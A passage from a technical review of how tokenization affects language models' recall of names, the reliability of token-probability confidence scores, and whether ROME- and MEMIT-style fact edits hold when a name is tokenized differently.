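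An and Rudinger put names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer should not depend on what anyone is called. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer when it contained a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the story, for example, the model chose 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". The rates for hundreds of words made up each name's profile, and they checked whether a simple rule could tell two groups of names apart by their profiles. If the model treated the groups alike, the rule would be right about half the time. For the language model BERT, it was right almost every time, both for names that differed only in demographic group and for names that differed only in token length.

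So BERT treats short and long names differently even when the demographic group is the same. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same pattern, but more weakly. But An and Rudinger did not match the names on frequency, and within any group, names with more tokens are usually rarer. The profiles also measure which wrong answers the model tends to choose, not how many questions it gets right. The study is good evidence that tokenization doesn't fully explain demographic differences, but weaker evidence that token length has an effect of its own. It doesn't test factual knowledge.

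### Misspellings that break words apart

Typing errors can also increase the number of tokens. If "reason" is mistyped as "reaspn", the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fragmentation, rather than the longer prompt, is the main reason typing errors damage a model's reasoning.

They ran a controlled test of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 problems from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In two versions, they misspelled about a tenth of the words by replacing a letter with one from a neighboring key or swapping it with the next letter. In two others, they left the words intact and added fillers such as "um", or neutral words that made the prompt as long as the misspelled ones.

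| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 0.000 | 69.4% |
| Fillers added | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral words added | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Wrong keys | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

The claim rests on the comparison between neutral words and wrong keys, which have the same length but very different fragmentation. Accuracy was 2 points lower with wrong keys, or 10 problems out of 500. Both versions use the same problems, so a net difference of 10 would be distinguishable from chance only if the model's result differed between versions on no more than about 26 of them, which seems unlikely. Swapped letters caused as much fragmentation as wrong keys, yet accuracy was 2 points higher than with neutral words, so on average the two kinds of misspelling did no worse than neutral words.

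Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that swapped letters don't fit and rely instead on a regression over 4,160 cases from several models and tests. Each standard deviation increase in fragmentation was associated with 1.93 times the odds of a correct answer becoming wrong, or 2.84 times after adjusting for the change in length. But the share of words with errors ranged from 5 to 30 percent across these cases. More errors mean both more fragments and more missing or misleading letters, and the regression doesn't separate the two.

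Elsewhere in the paper, letter swaps at the same nominal rate lowered the same model's GSM8K accuracy from 69.8 to 42.0 percent. In the controlled test, swaps lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the test hardly reproduces the drop it was meant to explain.

Other results in the study suggest that fragmentation itself isn't what lowers accuracy. Zhu and colleagues imitated the mistakes that scanning software makes with printed text, such as confusing similar characters. On GSM8K, the heaviest dose of these errors fragmented the text about three times as much as letter swaps did, but Llama 3.3 70B still got 93 percent right, compared with 95 percent on the original and 79 percent with swaps. This test had only 100 problems, but the 14-point difference between the two kinds of errors is hard to dismiss as chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragments lower accuracy only when the model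 hasn't seen similar ones before.

Changes to numbers may matter more. When a swap changed a number in the problem, 77 percent of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33 percent when it changed only words. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which makes it a different problem. Zhu and colleagues note that a corrupted number is usually still a valid number and too short to split into more tokens. Some of the largest accuracy losses in their data must therefore come from lost information, not from how the tokenizer split the number.

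The study gives good evidence that typing errors hurt arithmetic and that a longer prompt isn't the main reason, but it doesn't establish that fragmentation is. It is even weaker evidence about recall, because a GSM8K problem supplies all the facts the model needs.

### The same letters in different tokens

Zheng and colleagues gave models the same questions in non-canonical tokenizations, which avoided misspellings, differences in rarity and changes of name. In one version, they randomly split each standard token into smaller tokens from the same vocabulary, with every possible split equally likely, including leaving the token whole. In the other, they split the entire text into single characters.

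Several of the twenty tests require short factual answers, including the three in the table below. In WikidataQA, the model completes statements of fact. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, and JeopardyQA has questions from the American quiz show. The table gives accuracy with the standard tokenization and the change, in percentage points, with each of the other two tokenizations.

| Model | Test | Standard tokens | Random cut | Single characters |
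|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | WikidataQA | 81.2% | −7.6 | −9.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 70.0% | −1.0 | −3.8 |
| | JeopardyQA | 49.4% | −5.6 | −8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WikidataQA | 78.6% | −12.4 | −18.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 76.6% | −9.8 | −13.6 |
| | JeopardyQA | 43.6% | −2.2 | −10.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | WikidataQA | 73.2% | −28.8 | −32.2 |
| | TriviaQA | 70.0% | −22.2 | −34.8 |
| | JeopardyQA | 42.6% | −21.6 | −24.2 |

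Every number in the last two columns is negative, so segmentation alone affects factual answers, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Random cuts lowered Qwen's average score on the three tests by 4.7 points, Llama's by 8.1 and OLMo's by 24.2. Cutting questions into single characters halved OLMo's score on TriviaQA but lowered Qwen's by less than 4 points. On TOFU, another test with short factual answers, random cuts lowered OLMo's score by 12.8 points, left Qwen's unchanged and raised Llama's by 1.7. Across all twenty tests, the models with higher scores on standard text also kept more of their performance, although three models are too few to establish a rule.

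Zheng and colleagues skipped some of the tokenizer's merges at random, with a probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The more merges they skipped, the more tokens the text took and the more accuracy fell. We would expect this if fragmentation caused the loss, but more finely split text is also less like anything in the training data, so unfamiliarity would produce the same pattern.

The experiment re-cut the whole question, including ordinary words such as "which" and "country" that the tokenizer would never normally split, so these drops don't measure the effect of splitting a name alone. A model could lose a point because it misread the name, the relation in question or the instructions. The results also don't apply directly to a rare name in its usual split, which the model has at least seen in training. They are for English, and re-cutting affects accuracy more in some languages than in others.

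### Why instruction tuning helps

The models in the table were all instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further on example requests and good replies. Base models, trained only to continue text, do far worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama requests split into single characters, at most 32 percent of the words in the replies were common English words. One base model answered a request for a recipe with phrases such as "I aam glade" and "haviin gauests". The reply was still about the request, so the model had evidently extracted some of its meaning.

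Two simpler tests suggest that errors arise because Llama 3.1 8B mistakes unusual tokens for misspellings. In the first, the model had to repeat words that it received as single characters. The base version got 90.8 percent right and the instruction-tuned version 92.0 percent, so both could read them. In the second, the model was given a correctly spelled word in single characters next to a misspelled word, and had to say which one was misspelled. The base version scored 48.2 percent and the instruction-tuned version 55.8 percent, about what they would get by guessing.

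A base model has learned to continue text in the same style, so it follows text that looks misspelled with more misspellings. Instruction tuning teaches a model to write a clean reply no matter how the request looks.

To find which part of the training matters, Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama model in several ways and measured the share of common English words in its replies to requests split into single characters. With normal tuning, the share was 79 percent. The model also did well when they replaced the usual markers between request and reply with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels. When they removed the labels and ran the request and reply together, the share fell to 7 percent. When they kept the markers but put them in the middle of an ordinary passage, it was only 18 percent. The model needs examples in which the request and reply are separate pieces of text with a marker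 between them.

A base model that produces nonsense after an unusual tokenization may therefore still have learned the fact, even though experiments on base models count a garbled answer as a failure of recall. Instruction tuning largely fixes the garbled writing, but the table shows that accuracy still falls. The model may be treating an unusual name as a misspelling, replacing it with a better-known name, and answering about that instead, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

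### How much remains once rarity is allowed for

The best available estimate for names alone still comes from Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with capital cities, in which splitting a country's name in two lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 95 to 88 percent. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell by a similar amount when Zheng and colleagues re-split whole questions at random. Both experiments split familiar words in unfamiliar ways, which probably lowers accuracy more than splits that were common in training. An ordinary split is therefore likely to lower a capable model's accuracy by a few percentage points at most when the name appeared reasonably often in training, and the drop may be close to zero.

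Rarity has a much larger effect than splitting. Calderon and colleagues found a 25-point gap in GPT-5's direct recall of stored facts between the most-viewed and least-viewed Wikipedia pages. Splitting might explain a small part of that gap, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it explains most of it.

The estimate is least certain for very rare names, where splitting might matter most. A model learns to combine the pieces of "Helsinki" from thousands of examples, but it may see the pieces of "Praskalo" together only a handful of times, which could leave it unable to combine them reliably. In that case, rarity and splitting would each increase the other's effect on accuracy, and there would be no single answer to how much each contributes. None of the experiments that tokenized the same text in different ways looked at rare names separately.

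Larger models may be less sensitive to rarity. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. In 17 of the models, the model ignored the false statement and answered from memory more often when the country's name was more common in ordinary text. This relationship disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest either that models trained on enough text store even rare countries securely or that the paper's measure of frequency doesn't match Qwen's training data. If the first explanation is right, an effect of splitting would be easier to detect in such models, because rarity would hide less of it. But no country is as rare in text as an obscure waterfall, and the test measures how firmly a model keeps to its stored facts more than how many facts it has stored.

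The missing experiment would control both how rare a name is in training and whether it is split. Researchers could invent several thousand people, write short biographies of them, and add each biography to the training text a fixed number of times, from a few to many thousands. One model would give half of the names their own tokens and split the rest, and a second model would do the reverse. Questions about the biographies would then show how much splitting affects accuracy at each level of rarity. Lesci and colleagues came close by comparing strings near the vocabulary cutoff, but they did not test answers to questions. Training models that differ only in their tokenizer also comes close, but it changes the tokens of every word at once.

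A simpler version of the experiment would need no training. RedirectQA already has thousands of names with counts of how often they occur in public training data. Splitting only the name in each question into more tokens would show whether the accuracy loss grows as names become rarer. The model would still not have seen these splits before, so the test would probably overstate the harm, but it would put an upper limit on the effect on the names that have the least evidence so far.

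## How token boundaries distort a model's confidence

Tokenization affects the names a model writes as well as the names it reads, so it also affects the usual measures of the model's confidence. Developers can use these measures to withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person. To measure confidence, a developer can ask the model to state a probability in words or look up the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. The second method takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes those probabilities, but the result depends partly on how many tokens the answer takes.

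### Scoring an answer of several tokens

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

No token's probability can be greater than 1, so an extra token can lower the product of the probabilities but never raise it. To avoid favoring short answers, researchers often use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares the geometric mean with the ordinary average. Some studies use only the first token's probability.

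Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.612, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85. Since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.612, the model is equally likely to write either one. The other scores don't treat them equally:

| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Ordinary average | First token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.612 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
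| 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.612, 1, 1 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

A system that accepts answers with a geometric mean above 0.8 would reject the first answer and accept the other two. In the third row, all the uncertainty is in the first token, and the two certain tokens after it raise the score from 0.61 to 0.85. A fixed cutoff is easier to meet for answers with more tokens. To reach a geometric mean of 0.95, a one-token answer needs a total probability of 0.95, but a three-token answer needs only 0.86 and a ten-token answer only 0.60.

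None of these scores is the probability that the answer is true, so researchers check them against accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands by confidence, usually ten, and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 0.5 on average. Rescaling every score in the same way can change ECE but not AUROC. Adjusting for length can change both, because it can reorder answers with different numbers of tokens.

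### Adding up every tokenization

The product gives the probability of one token sequence, but other sequences may spell the same text. The probability of the text S is the sum over all of them:

P(S) = Σ P(T), for every token sequence T that spells S

For "lowest" in the toy vocabulary from the first section, that means adding nine probabilities. The usual shortcut counts only the canonical sequence, so its estimate can be too low but never too high.

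*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) notes that computing the sum exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. Researchers estimate it by importance sampling. They draw K tokenizations from a simpler distribution Q, which gives the chance of drawing each one, and correct for that chance:

P(S) ≈ (1/K) × Σ P(T) ÷ Q(T)

In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) used 128 tokenizations per document to test English and German models trained on news. Counting the extra tokenizations lowered perplexity by about 0.3 percent on new English news articles and by up to 1.9 percent on scientific abstracts, which were less like the training text. On German web text, it lowered perplexity by 0.9 percent. Only about five of the sampled tokenizations contributed much to the total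 probability.

Cao and Rimell's method needed a particular kind of tokenizer. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) developed a method that works with any tokenizer and applied it to GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. The error from counting only the canonical token sequence, measured in bits per character, was below 0.5 percent in about half of their tests and never more than 2 percent. BLOOM's error was 0.1 percent for French and 1.3 percent for Basque, which made up much less of its training data. Geh and colleagues also found that the canonical sequence's probability is usually very close to the full sum, although they lacked the resources to test larger models. They still found that the non-canonical sequences contain useful information, which could improve results on question answering.

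The shortcut is accurate enough for ordinary text, but an average over whole documents can hide larger errors on the rare names that are often the answers to factual questions. Chirkova and colleagues estimated how much of each Wikipedia word's probability GPT-2 gave to the canonical tokenization. The share was over 99.9 percent for 90 percent of words. It was less than half for 0.7 percent of words, including "temnospondyls" and "Pugong", so the shortcut would understate their probability by more than a factor of two. For the names Urabi and Tonnante, the share was between 50 and 90 percent.

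A model's confidence in a repeated word also depends heavily on whether the word is split into the same tokens each time. Cao and Rimell measured the model's loss, which is higher when a word is less probable. On news articles, the loss averaged 4.19 for a word's first appearance and 2.59 when the word was repeated in the same tokens. When it was repeated in different tokens, the loss was 16.69, far higher than for a first appearance. These were unusual tokenizations, so the effect should be much smaller for two common forms such as "Paris" with and without a leading space. Still, a program that scores a name copied from the question could underestimate the model's confidence if the program splits the name differently the second time.

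### Strings just inside and outside the vocabulary

Summing over tokenizations corrects the score of a trained model, but it can't show what the model would have learned with a different vocabulary. The comparison that Lesci and colleagues made of strings on either side of the vocabulary cutoff addresses that question. It is a regression discontinuity design, a method from economics and other social sciences for cases where an arbitrary cutoff decides who receives a treatment. They ranked strings by the order in which BPE would add them, took a window of 5,000 around the cutoff, and fitted

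average log-probability = smooth function of rank + ψ × (1 if the string is in the vocabulary, otherwise 0)

Frequency changes gradually with rank, so a sudden jump ψ at the cutoff should come from having a token.

The largest effect, a factor of about 17, came from a model with 57 million parameters. Its average log-probability for strings just inside the cutoff was −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 had those strings lacked their own token. A perfect model would show no gap, because the probability of a text would not depend on how the tokenizer splits it. The gap dropped sharply early in training but then slowly grew again. It was about the same at 340 million parameters as at 850 million, so greater size may not remove it.

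That factor doesn't apply directly to confident answers. Log-probabilities of −7.72 and −10.60 correspond to probabilities of about 0.0004 and 0.00003, and an answer with a probability of 0.6 can't become 17 times more probable. But the study shows that the product can be lower for a split string than for an unsplit one that is about as common. Taking the geometric mean raises the score, and this effect depends only on the number of tokens, so there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

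### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

A prompt can distort the next prediction if it ends partway through what would normally be one token. The toy vocabulary splits "lowest" into [low, est] and "lower" into [low, e, r]. For example, suppose a model trains on equal numbers of both words and then receives the prompt "lowe". The next letter should be "s" half the time and "r" half the time. But the tokenizer turns the prompt into [low, e], which was always followed by "r" in training, so the model will be almost certain of "r".

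A space at the end of a prompt can cause the same problem, because " Paris" is usually a single token that includes the space. If the prompt already ends with a space, that token would add a second one, so the model has to continue from a lone space, which is much rarer in its training text. Lesci and colleagues call this tokenization mismatch and consider it a misuse of the tokenizer by the people running the model.

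One common correction, often called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate from there, allowing only tokens that match the removed text. In the example, the prompt becomes [low], and the next token must begin with "e". The tokens "est" and "e" are equally likely, so the chance of "s" is one half again. Removing one token isn't always enough, since a long word that is normally a single token may have broken into several pieces at the end of the prompt. A more thorough correction adds up the probabilities of all token sequences whose text begins with the prompt, wherever their token boundaries fall. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) uses this approach to convert predictions about tokens into predictions about characters. The approach requires more computation, but approximations make it practical.

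### When the first piece settles the answer

A model that writes a name in several tokens may have to choose the first token before the full name is determined. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.40 to the right answer, which is a single token, and 0.15 to each of three wrong names that begin with the token "Mar". "Mar" then has a probability of 0.45. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so it would write "Mar" and finish with a name less than half as probable as the right answer. The first-token score would also be misleading, because 0.45 is the combined probability of three names.

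After the first piece, the rest of a name is often easy to predict. For example, few words other than "Helsinki" start with "Hels", the first of its three tokens in Phi-3.5. If a model wrongly chose "Hels" with a probability of 0.5 and gave 0.99 to each of the other two tokens, the product would be 0.49 but the geometric mean would be 0.79. The later tokens raise the geometric mean, but they are only evidence that the model can spell Helsinki, not that Helsinki is the right answer. This problem comes from early commitment, in which the model settles on a name at its first token because it writes one token at a time without going back. A model that reasons first can reconsider a name before it gives the final answer.

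Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. They tested five models on three sets of word problems and computed confidence in two ways, from the final answer's tokens and from the whole solution. Using the whole solution gave a lower ECE for every model on every problem set, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. After a reasoning mistake, a model can assign the resulting wrong answer a probability close to 1, so the final tokens' probabilities reflect little of the earlier uncertainty. A reasoning mistake is different from a wrong first piece of a name, but in both cases averaging over the tokens that follow the mistake makes the model look more confident than it should.

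### Confident errors after instruction tuning

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how often five base models and their instruction-tuned versions gave confident wrong answers to 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the tuned models made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of at least tenfold in every pair. The increase was smaller, but still at least fourfold, when they gave the tuned models plain prompts without the usual chat formatting. Some counts differ between the paper's tables (Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one and 924 in another), but the increase is about tenfold or more in both.

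They also followed one family of models based on Llama 3.1 8B through four stages of training, and confident errors rose from 63 to 258, 621 and 852. The entropy of the first token, which is higher when the probability is spread over more options, fell from 3.6 to 1.9. Answers stayed at around three tokens, so changes in length can't explain the rise in errors. This is good evidence that further training concentrates the first token's probability on fewer options even when the answer is wrong.

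Huang and colleagues go further and suggest that fragmentation plays a part. They write that BPE breaks rare names into uncommon pieces and that a model that starts with a wrong piece continues along the wrong path. They did not test this, either by comparing confident errors for names with different numbers of tokens or by making a model start with a different piece to see what followed. They do reject what they call early commitment, by which they mean that a model settles on a token in its early layers. They found that the choice usually settles in about the last 15 percent of layers, but this has no bearing on whether the first piece of a name determines the rest.

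Some of their other results bear on fragmentation but don't settle the question. In a Qwen model's confident errors, 39 percent of the runners-up for the first token were single characters, such as "B" or "S". Huang and colleagues treat these as incoherent fragments, but a single letter can be the first piece of a real name. On questions about less well-known subjects, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42nd in Mistral and 16th in Qwen. In many of these errors, then, the right first token was not close to being picked, and the model probably had not learned the answer or could not retrieve it.

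Huang and colleagues' account of length is also inconsistent. In a proof, they assume that every token after the first has a probability near 1, which would give longer names higher scores than shorter ones with the same first-token probability. But confident errors made up 13.2 percent of a Mistral model's answers in a trial set of 2,000 questions and 7.25 percent in the full set. They attribute the drop partly to longer answers in the full set (4.5 tokens on average instead of 3.2), because later tokens can also be uncertain and lower the score. The trial set also contained more well-known subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate length.

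When Huang and colleagues counted confident errors, a Mistral model at an early stage of tuning looked far more cautious than it was because of the length and wording of its replies. It replied in sentences of about 11 tokens and made only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model. Ordinary words such as "The" and "official" can have low probabilities because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, and this lowers the geometric mean of the token probabilities. When the researchers reduced the confidence cutoff from 0.95 to 0.80, the tuned model had 1,473 confident errors and the base model had 1,341.

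### The same answer after different prompts

Token scores depend even more on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each model's answers fixed and computed the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities after three different openings. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

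| Text before the answer | Average score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" at the end of the user's message | 0.15 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question, then "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.19 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| A request for a guess and its probability, then "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.73 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE is almost the same in the first and third rows because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Between these two openings, ECE changed by an average of 0.287 within each combination. The scores were usually too low after the first opening and always too high after the third. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the opening also switched which had the lower ECE, the token score or the model's stated confidence. A cutoff chosen under one prompt may therefore fail under another, even for identical answers.

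Most of this difference doesn't come from token boundaries. Moving "Answer:" into the model's reply puts a space before the answer, which can change its first token, but this changed ECE by only 0.031 on average. Replacing the bare question with an instruction to give a short answer changed ECE by 0.175. Using only the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean of the token probabilities also had a modest effect, changing ECE by 0.05 to 0.06.

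Asking a model to state its confidence avoids calculating it from token probabilities, but the answer's wording still affects the result. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted versions of the same correct answer and asked how likely each was to be right. On average, the models stated a probability 0.114 higher for the dataset's main version than for the first alternative listed. The models also wrote the main version much more often themselves, so familiarity with the wording may explain the difference.

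### Confidence and the number of tokens in a name

Very few studies directly measure whether models are worse calibrated on names that their tokenizers split more finely, and none of them compares names with different numbers of tokens but the same frequency in the training data. The closest evidence concerns names in Indian scripts, for which a standard cutoff between yes and no can be in the wrong place. It is therefore reasonable to expect the geometric mean to overstate confidence in many split names, but nobody has established how large the error is or how much of it remains after allowing for the names' rarity.

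Researchers could test this fairly simply by taking questions whose answers have one to six tokens, matching the answers by how often they occur in public training data, and calculating ECE separately for each length. They would need to report the product of the token probabilities, their geometric mean and the first token's probability for the same answers, since a difference that appears in only one of these scores would come from the scoring rule, not the model. Re-splitting the answers artificially, as Zheng and colleagues did with questions, would work less well. Cao and Rimell's results suggest that the scores would fall sharply just because the model rarely writes such sequences.

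## Why edited or deleted facts can survive under another tokenization

Developers sometimes need to change what a model has learned without retraining it, for example because a fact is out of date or someone has asked a company to remove their phone number. Model editing replaces one stored fact with another through a small change to the weights. Unlearning aims to make the model behave as if it had never learned the fact. Many editing and unlearning methods search for the part of the network that holds the fact and change only that part. The change takes effect when the model reaches a particular internal state while processing a name, and that state depends partly on how the name is split into tokens.

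### How ROME writes a new fact

The best-known method of this kind is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues built on their finding that information about a named thing gathers at the last token of its name. ROME treats one MLP layer in the middle of the model as a lookup table. The first half of the MLP turns the state at a token into a long list of numbers, called the key (k). The second half multiplies the key by a matrix W to produce the layer's output, called the value (v):

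v = Wk

At the end of "The Space Needle", the value should contain information that leads to "Seattle". To make the model answer "Paris", ROME has to change W so that this key retrieves a different value, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

It first runs the model on the name preceded by 50 short random texts and averages the keys at the name's last token. This average is k\*. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower stays a tower. Finally, ROME replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ:

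Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The correction v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value that leads to "Paris" and the value the model retrieves now. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. C is the covariance of the keys, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text as KKᵀ, where each column of K is one key. The inverse C⁻¹ gives less weight to patterns that many keys share. Dividing the correction by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* gives Λ, which is scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. The method is "rank-one" because the matrix it adds is the product of one column and one row.

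### What a different key retrieves

If the same name is split differently, its last token may be a different piece, or the same piece after different ones. Either way, the model may produce another key, k′. Multiplying the new matrix by that key gives

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + r(v\* − Wk\*), where r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first term is what the model would have retrieved before the edit. The second is the correction multiplied by r, which measures how much the new key overlaps with the old one. The edit works in full when the keys are identical (r = 1) and does nothing at that token when r = 0.

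Suppose keys had only two numbers, and C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, meaning that the first number is usually larger. Let k\* be (2, 1) and k′ be (1.6, 0). Then

r = (2 × 1.6 ÷ 4 + 1 × 0 ÷ 1) ÷ (2² ÷ 4 + 1² ÷ 1) = 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4

Without C, the overlap would be 3.2 ÷ 5 = 0.64. The weighting lowers it because the two keys agree only in the first number, which is large for most names and so does little to identify this one.

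The model now receives 40 percent of the correction, and whether that is enough depends on the edit's margin. Say that "Seattle" originally scores 6 points higher than "Paris", and the full correction moves the difference by 10 points, so that "Paris" leads by 4. If these are the only two candidates, "Paris" has a probability of 98 percent. With r at 0.4 the correction moves the difference by only 4 points, and "Seattle" still leads by 2, with a probability of 88 percent. The answer would change only if r were above 0.6. (This assumes that later layers pass the correction on in proportion, which is a simplification.)

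Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, point out that an edit of this kind leaves the old association in place and counteracts it with an added value. A weak correction can therefore bring back the old answer instead of producing nonsense. A larger correction would work for more keys, but they warn that large changes can destabilize the model. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) also found that ROME works almost as well without its localization step, with its success rate in Llama 3 falling only from 99.4 to 96.1 percent. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the stored fact is gone.

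### How much the keys vary

Yan and colleagues measured the overlap between keys in Llama 2 after rewording the name (as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"), shuffling its tokens, or putting a long unrelated passage before the prompt. Rewording and shuffling generally reduced the overlap from 1 to less than 0.4, while the unrelated passage reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. The researchers then measured how often edits made with ROME and MEMIT still worked. MEMIT is a later method that spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

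| Method | Original prompt | Reworded name | Shuffled tokens | Long passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0% | 61.0% | 13.0% | 89.8% |
| MEMIT | 99.3% | 73.3% | 30.0% | 92.3% |

None of these changes isolates tokenization. Rewording and shuffling alter the text itself, and a shuffled name is no longer really a name, so failing on it is hardly a flaw in the edit. The results also show that an edit can work despite low overlap. ROME's edits still worked for 61 percent of reworded names, so many of them must have had enough margin to tolerate the lower overlap.

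A bug in ROME's original code provides clearer evidence that the key matters. The formula's denominator uses k\* twice, but the code replaced one k\* with the key for the name alone, with no text before it. The two keys are usually similar, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found names in GPT-2 XL for which the denominator averaged 0.04 instead of the usual 9.60, which made the change to the weights enormous. One such edit raised the model's perplexity from 69 to about 26,000, so it could no longer predict ordinary text. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently identified the same inconsistency and found that either key works if the code uses it throughout.

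Nearly all the names that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were single tokens at the very start of the prompt. The first token has no tokens before it to provide context, and its key is very different from the keys at later positions. When Yang and colleagues corrected the code, the models no longer broke, but the edits worked for only 5 percent of these names in GPT-2 XL and 31 percent in GPT-J, compared with more than 90 percent of other names. Putting random text before the name at test time raised both figures to 100 percent. The name's spelling was the same in both tests, but its token probably wasn't, because in these models the token for a word usually includes the space before it. This is strong evidence that an edit can fail when the key for a name changes, but it doesn't separate the effect of a different token from that of a different position. Llama 3 and Mistral avoid this first-token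 problem because their tokenizers add a special token at the start of every input.

Keys can also be too similar, because several facts about one person share nearly the same key but need different values. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that MEMIT's success rate fell below 50 percent for batches of ten edits about the same subject, while batch size had almost no effect on edits about different subjects. Yan and colleagues found that the key for "Michael Jordan" was very close to the key at "Kobe" at the end of a passage about basketball assists. An edit about Jordan could therefore affect what the model writes about Kobe Bryant.

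The lookup account may also be less complete for some model families. Choe and colleagues found that recall in Qwen models depends unusually heavily on early attention layers, which ROME leaves unchanged.

### What the usual tests measure

Researchers usually judge an edit by three criteria. Reliability is whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, and generalization is whether it still does when the prompt is rephrased. Locality is whether other facts stay the same. In Meng and colleagues' main test on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100 percent of edited prompts and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit. Researchers test unlearning in a similar way, by checking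 that the old answer is gone and that other knowledge remains. Some also check whether an outsider can tell that the fact was in the training data.

These tests give the model ordinary text, which the tokenizer converts to its canonical tokenization. The paraphrases don't vary the key much either, because most keep the subject's name and reword the rest, as *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) notes. That study therefore added a test that replaces the name with an alias or synonym. In GPT-NeoX-20B, this replacement lowered ROME's success rate from 99 to 45 percent and MEMIT's from 77 to 31 percent. *Precise Localization of Memories* found smaller drops in Llama 3, from 99 to 75 percent for ROME and from 99 to 73 percent for MEMIT.

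Other results are much better. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks, for example, whether a change to the siblings of the musician Prince also applies to "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8 percent in every setting tested. However, the benchmark scores aliases only for edits that worked under the original name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a perfect alias score for MEMIT in Llama 3, but only 44 percent of the edits had worked under the original name. On the same alias test, *SUIT* (2025) reports 13 percent for MEMIT and 100 percent for AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge. MEMIT also scored only 7 percent on preserving related facts in that experiment, so its edits may have damaged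 the model more generally.

Even consistent alias results would not isolate the effect of tokenization, because an alias changes the spelling as well as the tokens, and the model may not link both names to the same person. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) found that edits made in one language often fail to carry over to another, but this result has the same problem.

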